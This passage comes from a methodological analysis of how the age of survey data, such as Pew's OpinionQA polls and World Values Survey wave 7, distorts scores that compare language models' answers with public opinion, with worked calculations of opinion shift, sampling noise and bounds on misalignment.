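| *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, August 2026 | Wave 7, 2017 | Llama 3 70B | December 2023 | 6 | 9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026 | Wave 7, 2017 | Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 6 | 9 |

The publication date is a poor substitute for the training cutoff. The three studies from 2026 have smaller age gaps than Liu and colleagues' study from 2025, because they tested open models trained on text from 2023. Counting from fieldwork to publication would overestimate their gaps by about three years. Part of the delay comes from peer review. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* was submitted to the journal in November 2025 and accepted in July 2026.

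A single figure for the gap can also obscure a wide range. The gap for GPT-5 is seven years for the American answers in wave 7, but only about two years for the British answers of 2022 and one year for the Indian answers of 2023. The range is wider in GlobalOpinionQA, where the gap for Durmus and colleagues' model could be up to 20 years on the question about a possible war with Iraq.

Some gaps are negative because the survey took place after the model's training cutoff. Pew ran the last poll in OpinionQA in July 2021, a month after the cutoff of text-davinci-003. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues compared GPT-2, whose training text ends in December 2017, with two surveys. Pew's 2013 survey was four and a half years old by that date, but most of the wave 7 interviews took place after it. A poor match with wave 7 therefore can't be due to GPT-2 having newer information than the people surveyed.

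### Newer models, older answers

If researchers keep the same survey, the gap grows with each new model. Counting from OpinionQA's average date, it was two and a half years for text-davinci-003, almost five for GPT-4o and almost six for GPT-5. For a model with a January 2026 cutoff, it is seven years, or almost nine counting from the 2017 poll on guns.

This makes comparisons of successive models hard to interpret. Suppose that 50% of Americans supported some policy in 2019 and 60% support it in 2026. An older model gives "support" a probability of 52% and a newer one gives it 60%. Measured against the 2019 survey, misalignment rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so the newer model seems less representative, although it matches current opinion exactly. Conversely, a new model that gave "support" 50% would get a perfect score despite being ten points below current support.

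The evaluator compares both models with the same survey, so the change in score must come from their answers. But the evaluator can't tell from the scores whether the developer made the new model less representative or whether the model's answers reflect a change in public opinion. The versions that Chen and colleagues tested are an unusually clear case because they were three months apart and had the same cutoff. Public opinion on most subjects changes little in three months, so almost all of the difference must come from changes to the models.

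A longer gap does not always mean a worse result. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues tested models with cutoffs from 2017 to 2023 against the same 2013 Pew answers and reported that the more advanced models generally did better. The correlation between a model's moral scores and Pew's was −0.26 for GPT-2 Large and 0.57 for the much newer Gemma 2. Llama 3.3 was an exception, at −0.04.

These results don't show that the age of the survey is harmless, because some changes in opinion don't affect a correlation. If people in every country became more accepting of everything by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same, but an alignment score would change. Improvements in the models could also outweigh the effect of ageing data. GPT-2 is so weak that almost any modern model should be better at describing moral attitudes, even those of 2013.

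### How researchers describe the age of their data

Few of these studies discuss the problem, and those that do say little about its size. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that opinions keep changing but don't estimate how much.

Zhang and colleagues concede that wave 7 "may have certain temporal limitations" but call it one of the most recent and comprehensive datasets available. They add that outdated values are a problem for the whole field, and that collecting new data would take resources beyond the scope of their study. Their defence is reasonable, since wave 8 was not yet out and no newer survey matches wave 7's combination of countries and subjects.

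Newer answers did exist for some of the same countries. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* repeated its analysis with questions that the International Social Survey Programme, another cross-national project, asked between 2020 and 2023. It found the same main pattern as in wave 7, that models imitate people from richer countries more accurately. The paper used the second survey to check that the result held for other topics, but the matching result is also some evidence that the pattern isn't a product of old data.

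Zhang and colleagues also point out that they sampled people of different ages, genders and social classes. That makes the sample more representative of the public at the time of the survey, but it doesn't make the answers more recent.

Other researchers don't discuss the age of the survey data in their limitations sections. Liu and colleagues mention missing countries and languages but not the age of wave 7, even though they assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues discuss fixed answer categories, the choice of models and the wording of prompts, but not the 12 years since Pew's fieldwork. Williams and colleagues warn that the World Values Survey contains Western assumptions and is not a neutral standard, but they don't mention that its answers come from a particular time.

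Studies give different dates for wave 7. Both Utrecht studies give 2017 to 2020, Zhang and colleagues give 2017 to 2021, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* gives 2017 to 2022. Some of these differences probably come from successive versions of the data file. Calculating the gap from the last year of the range would give different results depending on the study, and none would be correct for the American answers.

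## Measuring how far opinion has moved since fieldwork

The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests fell from 35% in January 2019 to 28% in October 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) reports both results, along with the shares who chose the other three answers, so an evaluator can calculate how far opinion moved. The calculation is the same one OpinionQA uses to compare a model with the public, with the later survey in place of the model.

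### Calculating the shift for one question

The evaluator needs a repeated item, a question that a survey organisation asked again later with the same wording and answer options.

1. Search later surveys of the same population for the question. Pew publishes a topline with most reports, a document that lists each question's exact wording, its results and often its earlier results.
2. Check that the wording, the answer options and the group of people who were eligible to answer are the same at both dates.
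3. Take the weighted share for each answer, remove the people who gave none, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. Topline percentages already include the weights. For a smaller group, the evaluator has to calculate the shares from the answers of individual respondents.
4. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two dates and divide it by the number of steps on the scale.

$$\text{Opinion shift}(q) = \frac{WD(G_{\text{old}}(q), G_{\text{new}}(q))}{N-1}$$

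Here G is the distribution of people's answers at each date, and N is the number of ordered answer options. The calculation for the question about scientists follows.

| Answer | January 2019 | October 2025 | 2019, running total | 2025, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 35.4% | 28.3% | 35.4 | 28.3 | 7.1 |
| A fair amount | 51.5% | 49.5% | 86.9 | 77.8 | 9.1 |
| Not too much | 11.1% | 19.2% | 98.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
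| None at all | 2.0% | 3.0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The differences sum to 17.2 percentage points, or 0.172 steps. Dividing by three gives an opinion shift of 0.057. A model that matched the public perfectly in October 2025 would therefore have a misalignment of 0.057 on this question when scored against OpinionQA's 2019 answers.

The shift in opinion and the model's misalignment have to be measured with the same distance. GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, and on that scale the same change in confidence is 0.108. An evaluator who compared a Wasserstein shift with a Jensen-Shannon misalignment would understate the importance of the change in opinion by about half.

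Finding a later survey with the same question is harder than calculating the change in opinion. One question in OpinionQA is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In April 2017, 30% of Americans answered "a great deal", 29% "a fair amount", 27% "not too much" and 13% "not at all", according to Pew Research Center (2017). In June 2023, Pew asked whether it is too easy or too hard to obtain a gun legally, and 61% answered "too easy". Both questions are about how easily people can get guns, but their answer options differ, so the results can't be used to calculate how far opinion moved.

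Many questions were not asked again in any later survey. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) points out that even the General Social Survey, which has run since 1972, has asked most of its questions only once or twice.

### How far opinion moved in 72 countries

The broadest measurement of opinion change uses the human answers in ChronoCulture, a benchmark Saha and colleagues built to test whether models can tell one year's opinions from another's. They collected 408 questions that the World Values Survey or the International Social Survey Programme repeated with a consistent, ordered scale. They excluded questions about personal characteristics and about how often people do things, and required at least 500 respondents per question in each country and wave. They then removed answers such as "don't know", applied the surveys' weights, and measured the change with the formula above.

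Each of their 10,360 pairs consists of one question in one country at two dates between 1985 and 2022.

| Opinion shift | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.03 | 2,607 | 25% |
| Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| From 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

Opinion moved by 0.10 or more in about a fifth of the pairs. A shift of 0.10 is twice the difference between GPT-4.1's scores against Democrats and Republicans in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*.

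But these pairs usually cover much longer periods than the age gaps in studies of language models, because Saha and colleagues paired the oldest available year with the newest. Pairs from the World Values Survey can start as early as 1995 and end in wave 7. The International Social Survey Programme supplies more than two thirds of the pairs. Its questions on family and gender roles can span 34 years, from 1988 to 2022, while its questions on health span only ten, from 2011 to 2021. By comparison, the average answer in OpinionQA is less than six years older than GPT-5's training cutoff.

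The shifts can't safely be scaled down to a shorter gap. If opinion moved steadily for 24 years, a six-year gap would contain a quarter of the change, but if it rose and fell, it could have moved more in six years than the net change over all 24.

The choice of questions probably makes the measured shifts smaller. Kim and Lee note that survey organisations tend to add questions about a major social change only after it has attracted public interest. The first survey may therefore miss the start of the change.

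Saha and colleagues also show that an evaluator who looks only at the most common answer can miss many shifts in opinion. Among the pairs in which opinion shifted by more than 0.03, 68.2% had the same most common answer at both dates. In Bangladesh in 1996, 70.1% of people thought army rule would be a very bad way to govern the country. By 2018, 38.9% did, and the share who thought it very or fairly good had risen from 7% to 39%. The opinion shift was 0.25, but "very bad" was still the most common answer.

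The opposite error, in which the most common answer changes although the distribution hardly does, is less frequent and occurs in 8.5% of the stable pairs. Americans' views on conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs shifted by only 0.024 between 1987 and 1992, but "strong conflict" still overtook "not very strong". A benchmark that treats the most common answer as correct would show a complete reversal in the United States and no change in Bangladesh.

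### Ten questions that Pew asked again

Pew has repeated some questions from the polls that make up OpinionQA. The later results below come from its toplines on trust in science, international students (Pew Research Center, 2025), race (Pew Research Center, 2025), data privacy (Pew Research Center, 2023) and gun ownership (Pew Research Center, 2023). The percentages are as Pew published them, listed in the order of the answer scale. The shifts exclude people who gave no answer.

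| Question | OpinionQA poll | Earlier answers (%) | Later answers (%) | Opinion shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it good or bad for US colleges to accept international students? | W82, February 2021 | Good 80, bad 19 | September 2025: 79, 18 | 0.006 |
| Confidence in religious leaders | W42, January 2019 | Great deal 13, fair amount 44, not too much 30, none 12 | October 2025: 12, 44, 30, 13 | 0.010 |
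| Concern about how companies use your data | W49, June 2019 | Very 36, somewhat 43, not too 17, not at all 4 | May 2023: 35, 46, 16, 3 | 0.013 |
| Has the country gone far enough on equal rights for Black people? | W43, January–February 2019 | Not far enough 45, about right 39, too far 15 | February 2025: 43, 38, 18 | 0.025 |
| Limiting the number of Chinese students | W82, February 2021 | Strongly support 21, somewhat support 34, somewhat oppose 25, strongly oppose 18 | September 2025: 20, 30, 24, 22 | 0.031 |
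| Confidence in elected officials | W42, January 2019 | Great deal 4, fair amount 32, not too much 50, none 14 | October 2025: 3, 25, 52, 20 | 0.050 |
| Confidence in scientists | W42, January 2019 | Great deal 35, fair amount 51, not too much 11, none 2 | October 2025: 28, 49, 19, 3 | 0.057 |
| Concern about how the government uses your data | W49, June 2019 | Very 25, somewhat 39, not too 26, not at all 10 | May 2023: 31, 39, 24, 5 | 0.060 |
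| Is hunting a reason why you own a gun? (gun owners only) | W26, April 2017 | Major reason 38, minor reason 23, not a reason 39 | June 2023: 32, 20, 49 | 0.079 |
| Has science had a positive or negative effect on society? | W42, January 2019 | Mostly positive 73, equal 23, mostly negative 3 | October 2025: 61, 31, 7 | 0.081 |

The gaps between readings range from four years to almost seven, and no shift reaches 0.10. The average shift is 0.041, but the ten questions are not a random sample. They come from only five of OpinionQA's 15 polls and were chosen to include both stable and changing opinions.

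Answers to neighbouring questions in the same poll can change at very different rates. Confidence in religious leaders hardly moved between January 2019 and October 2025, while confidence in scientists fell noticeably. Over four years, concern about the government's use of data rose while concern about companies' use of it was stable. An evaluator therefore can't measure the shift on one question and apply it to the rest of the poll.

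### Opinions that moved and came back

Comparing opinion at only two dates can miss most of the movement between them. Pew Research Center (2023) lists the share in favour of stricter gun laws as 52% in March 2017, 57% in autumn 2018, 60% in September 2019, 53% in April 2021 and 58% in June 2023. Opinion moved by 0.077 between 2017 and 2019 and then most of the way back by 2021, so comparing only 2017 and 2021 gives a shift of 0.027. Pew asked this question in different polls from those in OpinionQA, so these results can't replace OpinionQA answers, but they show how answers to OpinionQA's own gun questions may have changed.

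The share who thought the country had not gone far enough on equal rights for Black people also rose and then fell, from 45% in early 2019 to 50% in October 2020 and 43% in February 2025. The 2019 answers are therefore a better guide to opinion in 2025 than answers from 2020 would be. A more recent survey is usually better, but not if it was done when opinion was at a temporary peak.

An evaluator should therefore take the later reading from as near the target date as possible. For example, the January 2019 answers about scientists are 0.057 from those of October 2025, but only about 0.02 from those of November 2020, when 39% had a great deal of confidence in scientists.

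Merging answer options can also hide changes in opinion. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who considered racial and ethnic diversity very good for the country fell from 57% in 2019 to 48% in late 2025, but the share who considered it very or somewhat good did not change. An evaluator who merged the two answers into "good" would miss this decline.

### When the parties move apart

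The change in opinion across the whole public may not match the change within either party. Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of Americans worried about how the government uses their data rose from 64% in 2019 to 71% in 2023. According to MediaPost's *Privacy, American-Style*, the share rose from 63% to 77% among Republicans and fell from 66% to 65% among Democrats.

Old answers can make a model appear to lean toward the wrong party. Suppose a model assigns a 77% probability to being worried, exactly the Republican share in 2023. That is 14 points from the Republican share in 2019 and 11 points from the Democratic share, so an evaluator using the 2019 answers would conclude that the model is slightly closer to Democrats.

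Overall support for limits on Chinese students fell from 55% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans tend to view international students positively, though some support limitations* (2025) attributes this largely to Democrats, since support among Republicans did not change. The national shift of 0.031 therefore understates the change among Democrats and overstates it among Republicans.

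Studies that score models against separate groups need to estimate how far each group's opinion has shifted since fieldwork. These estimates have more sampling error because each group is much smaller than the full sample.

### Why opinion changes, and how fast

Public opinion changes mainly when older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, or when adults change their minds. Saha and colleagues cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who linked changes in values to generational change, economic development and political transformation.

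*Generational replacement* is slow. If adult life lasts about 60 years, new adults replace roughly one sixtieth of the adult population each year, or 13% in eight years. If these newcomers are 30 percentage points more likely to support some policy than the people they replace, national support rises by four points over eight years, a shift of 0.04 on a question with two answers. Over 30 years, half the adult population is replaced and support rises by 15 points. Long comparisons like those in ChronoCulture allow far more time for replacement than the gap between fieldwork and evaluation in a typical study.

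The difference between age groups gives a rough idea of how much opinion will change as younger adults replace older ones. In September 2025, 76% of Republicans under 50 thought it good for American universities to accept international students, compared with 56% of older Republicans. If new adults differed from the people they replaced by the same 20 points, the share of Republicans holding this view would rise by less than three points in eight years. This estimate assumes that young people will keep their views as they age.

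*Individual change* can be much faster. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% in November 2020 to 29% in December 2021. Replacement affects fewer than 2% of adults in a year, so it would have lowered the share by less than two points even if everyone who died had great confidence and no new adult did. Unless something went wrong with the survey, most of the fall must have come from people changing their minds.

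Strong confidence also declined in a second survey, which makes a fault in the first survey a less likely explanation. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that the share of people with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell sharply in the General Social Survey in 2022. In the same survey, the share with at least some confidence has stayed above 80% for 50 years. The two surveys use different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

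When replacement drives the change, opinion tends to move gradually in one direction, so an evaluator can reasonably estimate a missing year from the surveys on either side of it. When people are changing their minds in response to events, such an estimate may be badly wrong. For example, a straight line between the 2017 and 2021 readings on gun laws would put support for stricter laws at about 52.5% in 2019, when it was 60%.

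A panel can help to separate the two because the same people answer repeatedly. If a researcher had the individual answers and compared only the members who took part at both dates, any change among them would be individual change. But people leave panels, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Pew Research Center reports that by January 2026, only 40% of those who had agreed to join its panel were still active.

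### Changes in the survey that look like changes in opinion

A measured shift can also come from a change in how the organisation ran the survey. Small changes in method can alter the results as much as several years of real movement in opinion.

Wording can have a large effect on survey answers. In a late 2018 survey, Pew measured confidence in "journalists" and in "the news media". For journalists, 15% of respondents had a great deal of confidence and 41% a fair amount, compared with 10% and 38% for the news media. The distance between the two sets of answers is 0.053, which is as far as confidence in scientists moved in almost seven years.

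This matters for OpinionQA because the January 2019 poll asked about "the news media", while the October 2025 poll asked about "journalists". When Pew asked about journalists both times, confidence fell by 0.057 between late 2018 and October 2025. Comparing the two differently worded polls gives a shift of only 0.010, which hides almost all of that decline.

Some changes to a question's wording have little effect on the answers. In 2019, Pew asked how concerned people were, "if at all", about data privacy. In 2023, it dropped "if at all" from the questions about both companies and the government, but only concern about the government rose noticeably, so the edit is unlikely to explain the rise. Pew also reworded its question about equal rights in October 2020. The share answering "not far enough" was 49% in the last poll before the change and 50% in the next, so that change probably had little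 effect too.

Surrounding questions can change people's answers even if the wording stays the same. In September 2025, Pew asked half of its sample only about limiting Chinese students, as it had in 2021. It asked the other half about students from China and four other countries, in random order. In both halves, 50% supported limiting Chinese students and 47% opposed it, but people asked about all five countries took stronger positions.

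| Limiting Chinese students, September 2025 | Asked only about China | Asked about five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 20% | 25% |
| Somewhat support | 30% | 25% |
| Somewhat oppose | 24% | 20% |
| Strongly oppose | 22% | 27% |

The distance between the two halves is 0.035, slightly more than the 0.031 by which opinion moved from 2021 to 2025. An evaluator who compared the 2021 answers with the wrong half would get a shift of 0.061, almost double the correct figure. This mistake would be easy to make because Pew's article discusses the figures from the half that answered about five countries.

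*Interview mode* is the way people answer, such as online or by phone. Pew's panel answered entirely online between October 2016 and June 2024, a period that covers every poll in OpinionQA. Pew has since let some members answer by phone, but only 240 of 8,512 respondents did so in January 2026. Even if those 240 answered 20 points differently from everyone else, they would move the overall result by only about half a point before weighting.

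Comparing an online poll with one done entirely by phone is much riskier. In a phone survey in October 2019, 69% of Americans thought it very important for the United States to be a world leader in science. In September 2022, 54% of the online panel thought so. The distance is 0.064, but nobody can tell how much of that is a change of opinion and how much comes from speaking to an interviewer. The same two surveys produced 82% and 81% on whether government spending on research is worthwhile, so an evaluator can't apply one correction to every question. Pew prints its phone results separately from the online trend, and evaluators should keep them separate too.

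*Panel composition* is harder to check. Two reasons for caution are that Pew switched from phone to postal recruitment in 2018 and that few of the people it approaches end up answering. The cumulative response rate for the January 2026 survey was 3%. Weighting corrects the balance of age, education, party and other known characteristics, but it can't fully correct for differences in opinion between people who join a panel and otherwise similar people who don't.

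Questions with stable answers offer a partial check for faults in the survey panel. A fault that affected the whole panel, such as new members who were more trusting of everyone, should change many answers at once. Confidence in religious leaders was almost identical in January 2019 and October 2025, while confidence in scientists fell. A general change in the panel is therefore a poor explanation for the fall, although a fault that affects only views on science remains possible.

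### How much difference chance alone produces

Two surveys of the same population would give slightly different results even if nobody had changed their mind, because each one reaches different people. An evaluator needs to know the size of this noise before treating a small difference between surveys as a shift in opinion.

Suppose exactly half the population supports some policy at both dates, and each survey asks 1,000 randomly chosen people. The standard error of each result, which is the typical size of its random error, is

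$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000}} = 0.0158$$

The difference between two independent results has a standard error √2 times as large as that of either result, or 0.0224. On a question with two answers, the opinion shift is the absolute value of this difference. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the average absolute value is 0.798 times the standard error, so the two surveys will differ by about 0.018 on average.

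| People in each sample | Average distance with no real change | Distance that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.044 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.020 |

Chance usually produces smaller distances on longer scales, where few people choose the extreme answers. For the question about scientists, two samples of 1,000 would differ by about 0.011 on average through chance alone. The measured shift of 0.057 is about five times as large.

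Weighting increases the noise, because some people's answers count for more than others. The published margin of error shows by how much. For a simple random sample, the margin on a result of 50% is 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, so an evaluator can work backwards to the number of randomly chosen people that a weighted sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \left(\frac{0.98}{\text{margin of error}}\right)^2$$

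The 2017 gun survey had 3,930 respondents and a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, so it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people. The October 2025 survey had 5,111 respondents and a margin of error of 1.7 points, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 3,300. If two samples of 1,000 had weights as uneven as those of 2017, the average distance between them would rise from 0.018 to 0.032.

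Samples of particular groups are even smaller. The 2017 survey included 1,269 gun owners, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. The share of owners who said hunting was not a reason they owned a gun rose by ten points, about twice that margin, so the change is probably real. A change of three or four points would have been indistinguishable from chance.

Saha and colleagues estimated the noise in ChronoCulture by simulation. For each pair, they assumed that opinion had stayed as it was at the earlier date, drew two samples of 500 people from that distribution and measured the distance between them. They repeated this 200 times. The median distance was 0.016, and in a typical pair the distance exceeded 0.034 in one simulation in 20. They therefore treat shifts of up to 0.03 as stable. Every shift of 0.10 or more was larger than chance would normally produce, as were 90.1% of those between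 0.03 and 0.10.

They call the estimate conservative because most of the surveys had more than 500 respondents. That is fair for lightly weighted surveys. But a national sample of 1,200 with weights as uneven as those in Pew's 2017 survey would be only as precise as a random sample of fewer than 400 people, so the noise would be greater than they assumed.

Pew publishes whole percentages, so rounding can also make a calculated shift wrong by up to 0.01 on a question with two answers. The shift of 0.006 on accepting international students could therefore be zero.

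Averaging over many questions does not cancel out noise, because a distance can never be negative. If opinion stayed the same on 100 questions with two evenly split answers and samples of 1,000, the average measured shift would still be about 0.018. Noise inflates small shifts much more than large ones, so subtracting 0.018 from every shift would not correct them. With the same samples, a true shift of 0.01 would be measured as 0.020 on average, and a true shift of 0.05 as almost exactly 0.050. A better method is to repeat the simulation by Saha and colleagues for each question, using the effective sample sizes, and report the result next to the measured shift.

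## Calculating how much misalignment opinion change could explain

Suppose a study reports a misalignment of 0.20 between a model and the public of 2019, and later polls show an average opinion shift of 0.05 on the same questions. The model's misalignment with today's public must then be between 0.15 and 0.25. An evaluator can calculate this range without the model's answers, which helps when a study publishes only its scores. Anyone who has both the model's answers and current survey results for every question can recalculate the score instead.

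### The limit for one question

The range follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The Wasserstein distance adds up gaps between running totals. Each gap obeys the rule, so the sum does too. For a question q,

$$m_{\text{old}}(q) - s(q) \;\le\; m_{\text{now}}(q) \;\le\; m_{\text{old}}(q) + s(q)$$

Here m is the model's misalignment with the public in the old or the current survey, and s is the opinion shift between the two surveys. Replacing old answers with current ones can therefore change the model's misalignment on a question by at most s.

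The Jensen-Shannon distance in GlobalOpinionQA obeys the same rule, but only because its definition includes a square root. Some studies leave out the root and report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which breaks the rule. On a yes-or-no question, the divergence between a public that all answers yes and one that all answers no is 1, but the divergences between each of them and an evenly split public add up to only 0.62. An evaluator working with divergences needs to take the square root for each question before subtracting a shift from a misalignment.

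The following invented item has four ordered answers.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Model's misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | |
| Old public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.233 |
| Current public, if opinion moved towards the model | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0.150 |
| Current public, if opinion moved away from the model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.317 |

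The old public's running totals are 40, 70 and 90, and the model's are 10, 40 and 80. The gaps add up to 70 points, or 0.70 steps, and dividing by three gives 0.233. The opinion shift is 0.083 in both versions of the current public.

If opinion moved towards the model, the misalignment falls by the full 0.083, so opinion change explains 36% of the original figure. If opinion moved away from the model, the misalignment rises by the same amount, so the evaluation based on the old survey understated it. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the size of the shift alone.

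The misalignment falls by the full shift only when the public's running totals all move towards the model's without passing them, and rises by the full shift only when they all move away. If the movement is mixed, the misalignment changes by less. For example, if the public had gone from 40/30/20/10 to 30/50/10/10, the shift would be 0.067, but the misalignment would still be 0.233, because the first running total moved ten points closer to the model's and the second moved ten points further away.

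Opinion can also move past the model's figure. If support for a policy rises from 50% to 60% and a model puts it at 55%, the misalignment is 0.05 at both dates, although opinion shifted by 0.10.

### Averages over many questions

The rule holds for every question, so it also holds for the average. The model's average misalignment with the present public is at least its average misalignment with the old survey minus the average shift in public opinion.

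The true change in an average score is usually much smaller than the limit, because every shift in opinion adds to the limit, whatever its direction, but the effects of shifts on the score can cancel. If a dataset contained two questions, one for each version of the current public in the table, the new misalignments would be 0.150 and 0.317. Their average is 0.233, the same as the old figure, even though opinion shifted by 0.083 on both questions. An unchanged average score is therefore poor evidence that the old answers are still accurate.

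An evaluator who has the misalignment and the shift for each question can get a narrower range than the averages give.

| | Old misalignment | Opinion shift | Possible current misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Question 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Average, calculated question by question | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Average, calculated from the averages alone | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.27 |

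On question 2, the model almost matched the old public, but the public then moved ten times as far as the distance between them, so the model must now be much further from the public. Comparing the questions separately shows that the misalignment has certainly grown. An evaluator who used only the averages might wrongly conclude that opinion change explains up to two thirds of the misalignment.

The limit applies only to questions that pollsters asked again later. If they repeated 20 of a dataset's 100 questions, the evaluator should calculate the misalignment and the opinion shift on those 20 and make no claim about the other 80. Sampling noise also inflates measured shifts, so the limit tends to overstate how much of the misalignment opinion change could explain.

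### How much of GPT-5's misalignment could be due to age

Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored 0.862 on average against wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which leaves a misalignment of 0.138. In ChronoCulture, the collection of repeated survey questions built by Saha and colleagues, opinion shifted by less than 0.10 in 79% of pairs. Most of these shifts are smaller than GPT-5's misalignment, but still too large for an evaluator to ignore.

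The next table shows what different average shifts would imply. The 0.041 shift is the average for the ten repeated Pew questions in the previous section. The 0.074 shift is a rough average for ChronoCulture, calculated by assuming that pairs lie in the middle of their published bands and that the largest shifts average 0.25.

| Average opinion shift | Lowest possible misalignment for GPT-5 | Most that opinion change could explain |
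|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.108 | 22% |
| 0.041 | 0.097 | 30% |
| 0.074 | 0.064 | 54% |
| 0.10 | 0.038 | 73% |

Some misalignment remains even in the last row, and any of these percentages would require opinion to have moved directly towards GPT-5's answers on almost every question.

These figures are only indicative, because the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues used 144 questions from a single wave, while ChronoCulture also draws on a second survey programme and often spans far longer periods than GPT-5's age gap. GPT-5's score is also an average over 66 countries and regions, so a proper limit on how much misalignment opinion change could explain would require the average opinion shift for the same places.

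A more basic difficulty is that ChronoCulture ends in 2022 and mostly measures how opinion changed before or during wave 7, but for GPT-5 the change after wave 7 matters. Past change is a reasonable guide to the likely size of later change, but it can't set an upper limit on it.

Saha and colleagues also made a comparison using the same questions throughout. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to predict a country's answers without naming a year, then measured the distance to the closest available survey. The median distance was 0.079 where two survey years were available and 0.053 where there were five. The second figure is lower partly because more surveys give more chances of a close match. So even if an evaluator chose the closest year for each question, a typical prediction would still be off by about 0.05 to 0.08. These were predictions about named countries, and default answers may be further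 off.

For older models, the age of the survey explains little of the misalignment. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a misalignment of 0.295 with political moderates in OpinionQA, and an average shift of 0.041 could explain at most 14% of that. The real share is probably smaller, because the ten Pew questions cover the whole public and span longer intervals than this model's age gap of two and a half years.

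### A test with predictions made before the survey

Another way to separate opinion change from model error is to record a model's predictions before anyone answers the survey. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of adults in Baltimore City and the surrounding county.

The researchers built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, and asked it to answer the next survey as that person. On 8 July 2026, before fieldwork began, they registered their planned analysis and the predictions for 22 questions that had not been in the 2025 survey or had changed since. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 people, which GPT-4.1 can't have memorised because it made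 its predictions first.

Bafna and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the model could put questions in the right order, since survey designers want to know which questions will get high, low or varied answers. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| What the model had to rank the 22 questions by | Rank correlation with the 2026 answers | Correlation between two random halves of the human sample |
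|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The first figure was 0.62 in the registered predictions. The researchers used the stored responses, and no data from 2026, to correct a coding error that had discarded valid answers to four questions. Training GPT-4.1 on answers from earlier surveys improved its ranking of spread to about 0.44 but did not improve its ranking of averages.

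On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error in the predicted average answers was 0.06, and 14 of the 22 predictions were within 0.10. Some errors were much larger, such as 0.37 for how often residents walk, where the model predicted a few times a week and the average answer was closer to a few times a month.

To find out whether changing answers could explain the remaining error on the new questions, Bafna and colleagues looked at 44 other questions that the survey had asked in both 2025 and 2026. The ranking by average answer was almost the same in both years, with a correlation of 0.98, so they concluded that change between the years does not explain the error.

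That inference is only partly sound, because a ranking can stay almost the same while the answers change. If every average rose by 0.10, the rank correlation would be 1, but every prediction based on the old answers would be wrong by 0.10. The average answers to some of the 44 questions did change that much in a single year. Average worry about affording food fell from 0.35 to 0.23, about medical costs from 0.40 to 0.30, and about housing from 0.34 to 0.24. On this scale, an opinion shift is at least as large as the change in the average answer, so opinion on each of these questions shifted by at least 0.10.

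One of the 22 questions asked whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours. The survey had also asked this in 2025, and every simulated respondent repeated the 2025 answer in its profile. The predicted average was therefore the 2025 average, 0.36, while the actual 2026 average was 0.62. Change between the years accounts for the whole error of 0.26, about a tenth of the total error across the 22 questions. The weather probably caused this change, rather than a shift in attitudes.

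The researchers analysed six questions about transport problems separately and found the opposite result. The model again copied the 2025 answers, but the averages moved by only 0.00 to 0.03, so copying worked very well.

The conclusion that opinion change isn't the main cause is convincing for the worst errors. The model missed by about 0.30 on where people would like to live in three years and by 0.37 on walking, while the largest changes listed among the 44 repeated questions are around 0.13. The conclusion is less secure for the typical error of 0.06, because several of those changes are larger than that. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated questions are a different set from the new ones, so the comparison is "a benchmark and not a decomposition". The 2024 survey would allow a more direct test, because it included ten of the 22 questions.

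The study also covers only the Baltimore metropolitan area over one year, so the stability it found is weak evidence that opinion in the whole country is stable over a gap as long as the one between OpinionQA and GPT-5. Many of its questions were about habits and local conditions, not the political and moral views in OpinionQA.

### Which conclusions could reverse

An average shift of 0.04 hardly affects the finding that text-davinci-003 was far from the American public, but it could overturn a finding that depends on a difference of 0.01.

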